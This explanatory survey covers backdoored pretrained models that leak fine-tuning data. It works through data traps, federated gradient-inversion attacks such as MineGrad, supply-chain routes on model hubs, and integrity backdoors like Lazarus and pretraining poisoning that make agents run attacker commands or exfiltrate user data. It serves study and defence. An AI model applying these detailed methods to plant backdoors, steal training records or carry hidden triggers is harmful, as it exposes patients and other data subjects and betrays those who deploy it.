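# Backdoored pretrained models that leak fine-tuning data: threat model, known attacks and defences

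## How a downloaded model can endanger the data it is fine-tuned on

A privacy backdoor is a hidden change to a pretrained model that makes the model leak the data it is later fine-tuned on. A pretrained model is one that its maker has trained on broad data and released for others to adapt. If it serves many tasks, it is also called a foundation model. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller dataset, which is often private. Organisations fine-tune existing models because most cannot afford to train a large one from scratch. Many get their starting model from a public hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one.

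In a privacy backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a model once, before release. When the victim downloads the model and trains it on private records, the training leaves those records, or traces of them, where the attacker knows to look. The attacker never has to break into the machine that holds the data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, recovered whole training examples from fine-tuned image and text models in this way. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *PreCurious*, used a gentler kind of tampering that makes a language model memorise more of its fine-tuning data.

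Liu and colleagues mention a scenario in which a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its patients' health records, then lets other hospitals send it queries and receive its output through an API. Suppose the hospital got the original model from a stranger's page on a hub. The stranger is the attacker and the hospital is the victim, though the patients have the most to lose.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

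A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that fix how it turns an input into an output. For a language model the output is a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a given text. If the text has tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and the model with weights $\theta$ gives the true next token the probability $f_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the loss is

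$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log f_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

A token the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to this sum, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. A low loss on a patient note therefore means the model predicts the note's wording well. This matters to attackers because models tend to predict texts from their training set better than similar texts from elsewhere.

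Training pushes the loss down. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ has one number for each weight, and that number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight went up a little. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, takes a small batch of records, computes the gradient on them, and moves every weight a short step the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},$$

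where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Then it takes the next batch, and after going through the whole dataset (an epoch) it usually goes through again.

So each training step adds to the weights a quantity that depends on particular patient notes. Over thousands of steps these contributions add up and become hard to separate, which is much of why nobody can simply open a fine-tuned model file and read the notes. Feng and Tramèr's attack works by keeping a few contributions separate until the end of training.

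Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added beside them. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 LoRA update represents the change to that matrix as the product of two thin matrices with about 65,000 numbers in total. Other methods that save resources train only the top few layers, or insert small trainable blocks (adapters) between frozen layers.

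A hospital with one graphics card would probably choose LoRA, but Feng and Tramèr assume full fine-tuning and leave LoRA to future work. Liu and colleagues exploit the fact that LoRA freezes most of the tampered model, which gives the attacker more influence over how the small trainable part behaves.

### Privacy backdoors and integrity backdoors

Most research on tampered models concerns a different harm. An integrity backdoor makes a model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears in its input and behave normally on all other inputs. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this as a learned conditional instruction to carry out the attacker's chosen action when given the trigger phrase. In the hospital's case, a certain phrase in a referral letter might cause the model to recommend the wrong drug.

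A privacy backdoor needs no trigger phrase, because the victim's training activates it. The hospital's model might give sound answers about every patient for years while its weights hold the text of somebody's psychiatric notes. Fine-tuning may weaken or erase an integrity backdoor, but until it begins there is no private data for a privacy backdoor to capture.

An integrity backdoor built to steal data can look like a backdoor that leaks fine-tuning data. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (April 2026) describes training an agent (a model that can use tools such as search) so that queries on certain subjects make it look up what it has stored about the current user and send this out in a request that resembles a web search. This is a serious breach of privacy, but the data comes from the user's live session, not from the records used to fine-tune the model.

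### Three degrees of leak, and the baseline

What an attacker gets out of the hospital's model can range from one bit of information to a complete document.

Membership inference reveals one bit: whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training set. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on notes from its HIV clinic, learning that a note about a named man was in the training set gives away his diagnosis.

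Researchers often report how many true members an attack finds at a fixed, very low false-alarm rate, because false alarms may otherwise outnumber correct matches. An attacker who tests notes from 10,000 people who are not in the fine-tuning data would wrongly identify about 100 of them as members at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only about one at 0.01%.

In partial extraction the attacker obtains text they did not have before: an email address, a phone number, a line of a discharge letter. Liu and colleagues define extraction as the verbatim recovery of a subsequence of the training data, and call it targeted if the attacker fixes the format of the secret in advance. In the untargeted version the attacker collects a great deal of model output and sees how much of it matches the training set. (Only an experimenter can count the matches exactly, since a real attacker has no copy to check against.)

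Full reconstruction means recovering an entire record. Feng and Tramèr did this for dozens of fine-tuning examples, though the images were scaled down and in greyscale.

Models leak some of their training data even without tampering. Membership inference and extraction both began as attacks on ordinary models that had memorised part of their training data. If an outsider gets a patient's email address out of the hospital's API, that alone is not evidence of a backdoor, because the hospital might have leaked the address even if it had started from an untampered model.

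The thing to measure is therefore the difference. Liu and colleagues make this exact by running the same attack twice, once on a model fine-tuned from the tampered start and once on a model fine-tuned from a benign start, with the same fine-tuning procedure. The attack counts as an amplification of the risk if

$$\mathrm{Adv}(\text{tampered start}) - \mathrm{Adv}(\text{benign start}) > 0.$$

For membership inference, the advantage $\mathrm{Adv}$ is $2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1$, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. If an attacker guesses correctly 60% of the time when the victim fine-tunes an honest model and 80% of the time when the victim fine-tunes a backdoored one, the advantages are 0.2 and 0.6, so the backdoor adds 0.4.

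A comparison of backdoored and clean starting models needs to use the same fine-tuning method for both. Otherwise, researchers could easily attribute a leak to the backdoor when the method caused it. In models fine-tuned from a clean starting model, Liu and colleagues found that training only the top layers left the data most exposed to membership inference, followed by full fine-tuning and then adapters.

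The hospital cannot determine whether the model is safe by testing it before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues also require that the tampered model, as released, reveal no more about the victim's data than a benign one would. An attacker can meet this requirement with almost no effort, since a model cannot have memorised notes it has never processed.

### What the attacker can change, know and see

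Published attacks differ so much in their assumptions that a success rate alone is not very informative. It also helps to know what the attacker alters before releasing the model, what they know about the victim, and what they can observe after the victim has fine-tuned it.

Before release, an attacker can most directly compromise a model by altering its weights. Feng and Tramèr set selected weights to precomputed values, while Liu and colleagues further train a benign model on their own data. Neither attack requires pretraining a large model, so the attacker needs relatively few resources. An attacker without access to the weights may still be able to influence the training text by posting documents on the web where the developer's crawler will collect them. The attacker can also tamper with code distributed with the model, a separate kind of attack covered in its own section below.

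Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who also uses the model's documentation. The attacker publishes the model with a reasonable-looking recommended configuration, which suggests when to stop training and perhaps which tuning method to use. Most people follow such instructions when working with an unfamiliar model.

Neither paper assumes that the attacker has the victim's records in advance. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker has an auxiliary dataset from the same distribution as the private data, with no overlap between the two. An attacker targeting our hospital might use notes from another hospital. Feng and Tramèr assume less: their attacker needs only a rough idea of how the victim's inputs will be distributed, in order to make each trap respond to few of them.

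The attacks assume different training settings. Feng and Tramèr assume that the victim adds a new output layer and trains a classifier with stochastic gradient descent for several epochs. That would fit a hospital that sorts notes by urgency better than one that offers a text generator. Liu and colleagues assume ordinary next-token training, which suits the running example, and their attacker does not need to interfere with the training process or add records to the dataset.

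Attackers have the most access when they can see the gradients at each training step. In federated learning, many participants train one model together and send their updates to a central server, so a malicious server has this access. Attackers who work through a downloaded model do not, which makes their task harder because a captured record has to last until the end of training.

An attacker with white-box access can read the weights of the finished model. The hospital would grant this access unintentionally if it published the model or passed the file to a partner with poor security. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries, so what they can learn depends heavily on what the interface returns. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can learn the loss on any text they submit. Some interfaces return probabilities from which the attacker can calculate this loss. An interface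 that returns only text gives the attacker much less information.

Attacks that require more access to the fine-tuned model generally reveal more about its training data. Feng and Tramèr achieve full reconstruction from transformers, the architecture behind most current models, but only with white-box access. With black-box queries, they achieve perfect membership inference but can reconstruct data only from simple models. They describe the contemporary black-box attacks, including that of Liu and colleagues, as "easier to mount, but also less devastating than ours". These weaker attacks are probably more relevant to a hospital that keeps its weights private and serves the model through an API.

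### How a victim comes to load a tampered model

The attack requires the hospital to load the attacker's model. Liu and colleagues list several ways this could happen. Someone at the hospital might mistype the model's name when downloading it. An attacker might publish a malicious package with the same name as a real one and a higher version number, so that library tools install it automatically. An intruder might also break into the real repository and replace the file.

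The most likely way to end up with a backdoored model involves no mistake. In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues pointed out that people often run a variant of a model rather than the developer's original release. The variant may be a quantization (a copy compressed to fit smaller hardware), somebody's fine-tune, or a merge of several models. A hospital that wants a medical model small enough for its own server would search for such a variant. Zeng and colleagues warn that popularity is not evidence of safety, so download counts would not help the hospital choose. The attacker may not have to offer a whole model. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list posting backdoored adapters on sharing platforms among the standard forms of attacker access.

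Imitations of well-known models appear on Hugging Face. Sina's *HuggingFace现山寨OpenAI模型项目，内含恶意木马* (2026) reports that the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that posed as an OpenAI project and carried a trojan. In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that there were many counterfeits of Alibaba's open model Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency. One of the most popular contained no neural network.

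Official sources are safer, but attackers can compromise those too. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported that two releases of a Microsoft software package on PyPI, the main public index of Python code, stole login credentials. The same could happen to a file of model weights. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls this a model swap, in which an adversary trains a poisoned version separately and replaces the legitimate weights with it. The paper proposes signing each version and checking its checksum, a short code that changes whenever the file does. This would catch a swap made after signing, but it would not protect a hospital that downloads a variant published by the attacker.

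### Evidence from outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone stealing fine-tuning data through a tampered pretrained model. Researchers carried out all the demonstrations of this attack.

Known malicious uploads use cruder methods. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign hid a remote-access program for Windows at the end of the model file. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake "tuned" version of Meta's Llama that contained a credential stealer instead of weights. Hugging Face disabled the thirteen repositories the same day, and the JFrog researchers who found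 them saw no sign that the program had reported back from a real victim.

It is somewhat reassuring that a privacy backdoor is a roundabout method for most thieves. A criminal who can get malware onto a hospital's server can take the patient notes immediately, without waiting for a fine-tuned model and then finding a way to query it.

But the absence of known cases is weaker evidence here than it would be for ransomware, because a privacy backdoor might be used without anyone noticing. Malware leaves a program that somebody can find and take apart, whereas a privacy backdoor consists of ordinary-looking weights, and the theft may consist of API queries that look like anyone else's. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), which lists weights built to steal fine-tuning data among the known supply-chain attacks, observes that practical defences have focused on code that runs when a file loads. The hubs'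 scanners do not examine how a model behaves after loading.

### The integrity attacks of 2026

The November 2026 news coverage of tampered weights concerned integrity backdoors, so it does not prove that privacy backdoors work on the latest models. It centred on a paper by Zeng and colleagues, all at Microsoft, who call their method Lazarus.

Lazarus uses dormant neurons, which can be removed from a large model with barely any change in its predictions. The researchers look for them in the model's last feed-forward layer. Each neuron has weights that determine when it becomes active and other weights that determine which tokens it then makes more likely. The researchers rewrite both, so that the neuron stays inactive on normal input and makes the model output one particular token when the trigger is present. That token is added to the text and activates the next neuron, which produces the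 next token, and so on. A command of seven tokens takes about seven neurons. The researchers calculate the new weights directly and can then refine them with a few hundred training steps on those weights alone.

Seven tokens are enough if the model runs as an agent with command-line access, because a short command can download and start a program of any length. On Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the layer, using 23 example sessions. The model then issued the command at least 98.8% of the time when the trigger was present, and never without it in the sessions they examined. The attack was harder on Qwen3.6-27B, where editing six neurons with 23 examples made the model issue the command 51% of the time. Using about 2,400 examples raised this to 83.7%.

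These figures come mostly from recorded sessions and count how often the command appears, not how often an attack is completed. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) adds that the rate was about 99% when Nemotron generated text freely, and that one setup had a few false activations, with the model issuing the command in 0.14% of trigger-free sessions. On Terminal-Bench, a test of agent tasks, Qwen's pass rate fell from 46.59% to 42.05% after the edit. Someone without the original model for comparison would probably not find the lower score suspicious.

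The result was not certain in advance. Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models no longer worked on modern open ones.

Lazarus does not record training data, however. Its edited neurons write the same command whatever data the hospital trains the model on. A program started by that command could copy patient notes if the agent had permission to read them, but it would take them from the hospital's disk, not from the model's weights. The work is still relevant to the supply chain, because anyone able to make this edit could make a different one. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports Microsoft's warning that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an intruder the necessary write access, so models built in-house are exposed as well. Microsoft had not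 seen any attacker use the technique. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) also reports that AI agents can spot such edits (see the section on detection).

Two days after that post, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, covered poisoned datasets and model files that make coding agents run an attacker's commands. This too is an attack on integrity.

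An attacker can achieve something similar without touching the weights, by poisoning the pretraining data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which came from ordinary-looking poisoned documents stating that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. They then trained the models further on clean data to make them command-line agents. The backdoor survived almost unchanged. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. For the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of further training and 92.7% after the last. It was 51.9% at 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. A rare string of symbols was a much less effective trigger, with a success rate of 10.5% even on the largest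 model. On tests of general ability after pretraining, the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones.

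## Federated fine-tuning: reading private inputs from gradients

Suppose five hospitals want one model fine-tuned on all their patient notes, but privacy rules stop them from pooling the notes. Federated learning is a way to train it anyway. A central server sends every hospital (a client, in the usual term) the current model. Each client computes a gradient on its own notes and sends back only the gradient. The server averages what it receives, updates the weights and starts the next round:

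$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} G_i,$$

where $G_i$ is the gradient from client $i$ and $M$ is the number of clients in the round. In a variant called federated averaging, each client takes several training steps before reporting, and sends the total change in its weights. As Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Robbing the Fed*, point out, both large technology companies and hospitals have trained models this way.

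Whoever runs the server also supplies the pretrained model, and can change the weights that clients receive in any round.

### How a gradient can contain its input

Take a single unit in the first layer of a network. Its input $x$ is a list of numbers, and its output is

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $w$ holds the unit's weights, $b$ is a single number called the bias, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. When $w \cdot x + b$ is positive, the unit is active. Raising the weight $w_j$ slightly then raises $h$ by $x_j$ times as much, and raising $b$ raises $h$ by the same amount. The chain rule gives

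$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}.$$

The client sends both gradients to the server, which can recover $x$ exactly by dividing the first by the second, unless $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial h$ is zero.

For example, let $x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4)$, $w = (1, 1, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. Then $w \cdot x + b = 0.2$, so the unit is active. Suppose the rest of the network gives $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial h = 0.5$. The client reports a gradient of $(0.1, 0.45, 0.2)$ for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers $x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4)$. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the later layers.

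Now add a second record, $(0.8, 0.3, 0.2)$, to the batch. It activates the unit too, and say its $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial h$ is 1.5. The two gradients add up to $(1.3, 0.9, 0.5)$ for the weights and 2 for the bias, and the division gives $(0.65, 0.45, 0.25)$. This is one quarter of the first record plus three quarters of the second. Countless other pairs would produce the same three numbers, so the attacker can't pull the records apart. (Averaging over the batch changes nothing, because the batch size cancels.)

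If the second record had been $(0.1, 0.3, 0.6)$, then $w \cdot x + b$ would have been $-0.7$ and ReLU would have output zero. That record would have added nothing to the gradient, so the attacker could have recovered the first record without the second mixed in. The attacker therefore wants units that are active for exactly one record in the batch.

### The first malicious servers, 2021–2022

Some units do this by accident. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) tested a network of 1,000 units with ordinary random weights on a batch of 100 ImageNet photographs. The server could recover 21.8% of them perfectly from the gradients without tampering with anything.

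They then changed the weights to make such cases common. In each unit, they made a random half of the weights negative and the other half positive but slightly smaller in magnitude, so that for most inputs the weighted sum was below zero and the unit did not activate. The share of photographs recovered rose to 45.7%. For film reviews in batches of 100, the share recovered rose from 25.4% to 65.4%. With 200 reviews per batch, the attack recovered only 25.5% from the altered model, because more records activated the same units.

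*Robbing the Fed* separates the records more systematically. Each unit in an added layer measures the same simple property of an image, such as average brightness, but with a different threshold. Suppose three images have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A unit with threshold 0.4 is active for the last two, and a unit with threshold 0.6 only for the last. If both units feed into the rest of the network in the same way, subtracting the second unit's gradients from the first's leaves only the image with brightness 0.5. The attacker only has to know roughly how brightness varies across the clients' images. With 128 thresholds, Fowl and colleagues recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly. A version with a single narrow brightness band recovered one intact photograph from an update averaged over 16,384 photographs. Boenisch and colleagues objected that a layer with so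 many identical rows of weights is easy to detect.

Text is harder, because a transformer processes each token separately and its gradients mix all of them. Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Decepticons*, solved this in three steps. The gradient of the table that turns tokens into vectors already reveals which tokens the client used, with no tampering. To find each token's position, they planted thresholds like those above in the feed-forward layers and matched the recovered vectors against the known position vectors. Finally, they altered an attention layer to copy part of each sequence's first token into every other token of that sequence, as a label for sorting the tokens back into their sequences. On single sequences of more than 1,000 tokens, the attack put over 90% of GPT-2's input tokens in the correct position.

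These attacks are now mainly of historical interest. The largest language model that *Decepticons* covers has 124 million weights. All three papers also assume that clients return gradients for the whole model, but a client fine-tuning a large model today would more likely use LoRA.

### Attacks on LoRA and adapters

A client that uses LoRA returns gradients only for the small added matrices, so the server doesn't receive the large-layer gradients that the earlier attacks used. This gives some protection against a server that doesn't tamper with the model. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that LoRA gradients from vision transformers were enough to reconstruct low-resolution images but not high-resolution ones.

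A server that tampers with the model can get round the shortage. *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, 2025) presents PEFTLeak as the first successful attack of this kind, aimed at adapters in a vision transformer. An adapter contains units with a nonlinear activation, so the division still works, but it typically has at most 64 of them, against 3,072 in one of the transformer's feed-forward layers. PEFTLeak sets the frozen layers so that patches of the image pass through them nearly unchanged. It then spreads the patches across many adapters, each of which captures those from a particular position with particular statistics. The attack recovered large batches of small images with high fidelity, and smaller adapters did not prevent it, since the server could repeat the attack over several rounds.

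LoRA matrices have no such activation after them, so nothing silences the unwanted inputs. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, found another way to single out one token. In their notation, the gradient for column $n$ of the LoRA matrix $B$ is a weighted sum of the token vectors $y^{(i)}$ in the client's text:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B_n} = \sum_i \alpha_{n,i}\, y^{(i)}.$$

MineGrad addresses the same mixture problem by making one weight $\alpha_{n,i}$ so much larger than the rest that the sum is practically a multiple of one token's vector. The server poisons the pretrained model's position vectors (the vectors a transformer adds to each token to mark its position) with very large values in coordinates that differ by position. It also sets the other LoRA matrix, $A$, to pick out the coordinate for the target position. The server then rescales the gradient, subtracts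 the position vector and looks up which word the remaining vector represents.

In this way, an attacker can recover four tokens per layer from rank-4 LoRA modules, or 16 from four layers. A low rank is therefore little defence against this attack. DAGER, an earlier attack that needs no tampering, works only if the whole batch has no more tokens than the rank, which is usually between 1 and 64.

Sami and colleagues tested MineGrad on two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, using texts of 16 tokens and rank 4. On three of the four models they recovered the texts almost perfectly. Scores on BERT-large were somewhat lower. On GPT-2 they recovered more than 99% of tokens. Larger batches made the attack less complete:

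| Texts in the batch | Tokens recovered, across five datasets |
|---|---|
| 8 | 97.8–99.8% |
| 16 | 85.8–91.1% |
| 32 | 60.2–66.3% |
| 64 | 41.6–52.2% |

These percentages slightly overstate the attack's success. For a batch, the method recovers the set of words at each position, but not which words belong to the same text. With 64 patient notes in the batch, the attacker would have dozens of candidate words for each position and, unlike in *Decepticons*, no label for grouping them by note. Longer texts are also harder to recover, with recovery falling to about 79% for 32 tokens and the original word vectors.

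The more serious weakness is that MineGrad ruins the model. The model's attention layers no longer relate words to each other, and its classifier favours one class whatever the input. Sami and colleagues accept this, but argue that the attack needs only one round and that federated training often runs unmonitored on idle phones at night. This is plausible for phones but less so for five hospitals, where somebody would probably check the accuracy before the second round. By then, though, the attacker would already have the notes from the first.

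Two other attacks leave the model more usable. The first, *ReCIT* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025), keeps the model's structure but fine-tunes it in advance so that it memorises personal details more readily. The server uses the client's LoRA or adapter gradients to recover the context of a record, such as a person's name and the words leading up to a phone number, and then has the model complete the rest. Xie, He and colleagues report recovering up to ten times as many personal details as earlier attacks, and illustrate the attack on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, using a batch size of 4.

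In November, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that, unlike MineGrad, uses no malicious weights, so a client inspecting the weights would find nothing suspicious. The server only prescribes an architecture, a vision transformer in which every layer has its own trainable position vectors. The clients' gradients then contain more information about where things are in the picture. The server reconstructs the picture by searching for an image that would produce the same gradients, with help from an image generator trained on similar pictures. For single images from the CIFAR-10 collection, the structural similarity to the original (1 means identical) rose from 0.34 to 0.79. The improvement was still large with four images per batch but small with 16 or more.

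### Noise, clipping and pruning

Sami and colleagues tried several defences against MineGrad. Adding random noise to the gradients, with a standard deviation of up to 1, made little difference. Pruning also made little difference, even when the client set 99% of the gradient's entries to zero, because the poisoned design already makes most of them zero and concentrates the private data in the rest. Dropout, which randomly cuts attention links during training, helped in proportion to its strength. The attack still recovered over 92% of tokens at a dropout rate of 0.1 and about 60% at 0.4. Clipping, which limits how large a gradient can be, stopped the attack.

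Unlike MineGrad, the attack of Badiya and colleagues is vulnerable to noise rather than clipping. Clipping alone left the reconstructed images nearly as good as before, with a similarity of 0.77, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the similarity to 0.03. This is probably because MineGrad produces gradients too large for modest noise to hide, while gradients from an untampered model are small enough for noise to swamp. A client that doesn't know which attack to expect would need both clipping and noise, the combination used in DP-SGD, but Badiya and colleagues found that stronger perturbation made the trained model less accurate.

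### What secure aggregation changes

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual updates. Each client adds random-looking numbers to its update, chosen so that they cancel when the server sums the updates.

If all the clients receive the same model, summing their updates is like using a much larger batch. A hundred hospitals with eight notes each become one batch of 800, so more records collide. The attacker may still recover some records intact, but can't tell which hospital they came from unless the text identifies it. Fowl and colleagues therefore say that their 2021 attack reduces secure aggregation to "secure shuffling". In *Decepticons*, with updates summed over more than 100 users and sequences of 32 tokens, Fowl and colleagues still recovered almost all the tokens and put more than half in exactly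 the right place.

The protection weakens further if the server sends different models to different clients. Boenisch and colleagues describe an attack by Pasquini and others that uses this method to expose one client's update within the sum. MineGrad adapts it to LoRA by sending the malicious matrices to the target and setting both matrices to zero for every other client. Because the gradient of each LoRA matrix depends on the other matrix, the other clients' gradients are zero and the sum contains only the target's gradients. With two targets assigned to different layers, Sami and colleagues recovered every token of the targets' 16-token texts and about 80% of the tokens in 32-token texts. The results were the same with 25 clients as with 100.

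Clients could expose this trick by comparing checksums of the models they received. The server would then have to send everyone the same malicious model, which would leave the clients' gradients mixed together.

### When the attacker sees only the final model

All these attacks depend on receiving an update soon after the client computes it. An attacker who planted a model on a public hub gets, at best, the weights at the end of training. They can subtract the original weights from the final ones, but the difference is the sum of every step:

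$$w_{\text{final}} - w_{\text{start}} = -\eta \sum_t \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial w}.$$

Suppose a hospital trains on 10,000 notes in batches of 100. A unit that responds to one note in a hundred would suit a malicious server well, because about one note per batch would activate it. Over a full pass through the data, however, about 100 notes would activate it, and dividing the change in its weights by the change in its bias would give a blend of those notes. The unit's weights would also change during the pass, so it might respond to different notes in the next epoch.

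The division would still work if the unit had been active only once in the whole run, because the learning rate cancels. Feng and Tramèr therefore needed a data trap, a unit that captures one input and then stays inactive for the rest of training.

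## Data traps: storing a training example in the weights

Fowl and colleagues had already met a mild version of this problem in federated averaging, where each local training step shifts the thresholds that keep the records apart. They scaled up the malicious layer so that the shifts stayed small in comparison. With 64 photographs split over eight steps, about 70% were still identifiable. But fine-tuning can take thousands of steps, over which small shifts add up.

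Feng and Tramèr instead made one update very large. When a record activates the trap, a single training step writes the record into the trap's weights and pushes the unit so far below zero that no later record can activate it. They compare this to a latch, the circuit that holds a bit in computer memory.

### How a single update closes the trap

A trap sits in the network's first layer and computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$, like the units in the previous section. While it is inactive its gradient is exactly zero, so training leaves it as the attacker set it, however many batches go by. Suppose a record $\hat{x}$ then activates it, and write $g$ for the gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial h$. The training step changes the weights to $w - \eta g \hat{x}$ and the bias to $b - \eta g$. On a later input $x$, the unit's value before ReLU is

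$$h' = (w \cdot x + b) - \eta\, g\, (\hat{x} \cdot x + 1).$$

The first bracket is what the unit would have computed before the update, and the rest is the effect of storing $\hat{x}$. If $h'$ is zero or less for every record in the dataset, the trap is closed. Its gradient is zero from then on, and $\hat{x}$ stays in the weights until training ends.

This happens if $\hat{x} \cdot x + 1$ is positive and $g$ is positive and large. The attacker can guarantee the first condition by having the model work with inputs between 0 and 1, whose dot product can't be negative. For images, the dot product is usually far above zero, which multiplies the effect of the update. For example, the dot product of two uniform mid-grey images with 3,072 pixel values each is 768.

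The size of $g$ matters more. In the earlier example, with $w = (1, 1, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the unit's output on the record $\hat{x} = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4)$ is 0.2. A gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1 reduce this output only to about 0.1. The record would activate the unit again in the next epoch, and other records would probably activate it sooner.

If the gradient is 1,000, the weights become $(-19, -89, -41)$ and the bias becomes $-100.5$. These numbers are all negative, so no input between 0 and 1 can bring the unit above zero. The attacker knows the starting values, so they can divide the change in the weights, $(-20, -90, -40)$, by the change in the bias, $-100$, to get back $(0.2, 0.9, 0.4)$.

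In practice, the victim's training code averages the gradient over the batch. In a batch of 64, one record moves the weights a sixty-fourth as much as it would alone, so its gradient must be larger for the trap to close.

### Why the model has to misclassify the captured record

The attacker can't set the gradient directly, because it depends on the record's label and on weights that the victim chooses. Feng and Tramèr solve this by making the trap ruin the model's prediction for the record that activates it.

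The trap's output passes through a second unit, which multiplies it by a large number $a$, and then reaches the output layer, which computes a score (a logit) for each of $C$ classes. Let $v_i$ be the weight from the second unit to class $i$. The victim normally adds this output layer and initialises it at random, so the attacker doesn't know these weights. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $s_1, \dots, s_C$. If the record's true class is $y$, the gradient that reaches the trap is

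$$g = a \left( \sum_{i=1}^{C} s_i v_i - v_y \right).$$

The sum is an average of the outgoing weights in which each class counts in proportion to its predicted probability. The gradient is positive whenever that average is higher than the weight to the true class.

When $a$ is large, the trap's signal swamps the rest of the network. Nearly all the probability goes to the class with the largest outgoing weight, which we can call $j$, whatever the record contains. The average is then almost exactly $v_j$, so

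$$g \approx a\,(v_j - v_y).$$

This is positive for every true class except $j$ itself. Because the victim initialises the output layer at random, each class is equally likely to be $j$, so the true class differs from $j$ with probability $1 - 1/C$, or 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. The probability is the same even if some classes are more common than others.

Suppose there are three classes with outgoing weights of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.1, and $a$ is 1,000. An activation of 0.2 adds 120, −80 and 20 to the scores, so the first class gets nearly all the probability. If the record belongs to the second class, the gradient is $1{,}000 \times (0.6 + 0.4)$, which is the 1,000 used above. If it belongs to the third class, the gradient is 500, which is still enough.

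If the record belongs to the first class, the gradient is zero or slightly negative, since an average can't exceed its largest value. A gradient this close to zero would leave the trap as it was, still able to store the next record.

A record of that class damages the trap when it only just activates it. An activation of 0.001 gives scores of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.1, so the probability is spread over all three classes and the average weight is 0.26. This makes the gradient about −340. At a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises the unit's value by at least 34 on every possible input. Every later record then activates the trap, which ends up storing a blend of many records.

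Multiplying by $a$ strengthens the trap's signal, so that the gradient has the wrong sign for only one class. With a weak signal, it would have the wrong sign for every class whose weight was above the average, which is roughly half of them when the weights are random.

Feng and Tramèr write at one point that each trap can fail with probability $1 - 1/C$. This is a slip, because their derivation gives that value as the probability of success and $1/C$ as the probability of failure. Their formula for the expected number of captures from $k$ traps, $k(1 - 1/C)$, is correct.

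The attack is therefore weakest on tasks with few classes. If a hospital sorted notes into three levels of urgency, about a third of the traps would fail, and with two levels half would fail. An attacker can avoid this by publishing a complete classifier, for example one for medical images, which the victim then fine-tunes without replacing the output layer. The attacker can then connect each trap to a class that the records it captures are unlikely to belong to. When Feng and Tramèr tested this, none of the traps were unrecoverable, even with few classes.

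### How many records should activate a trap

A trap is useless if every record activates it or if none does. The attacker therefore sets the bias $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for only a small fraction $p$ of the victim's records.

The probability $p$ that a record activates the trap should be greater than $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of records in the dataset, so that at least one record can be expected to activate it. $p$ should also be far below $1/B$, where $B$ is the batch size, so that two records in the same batch rarely activate the trap together. If they do, the trap stores a mixture of both and closes.

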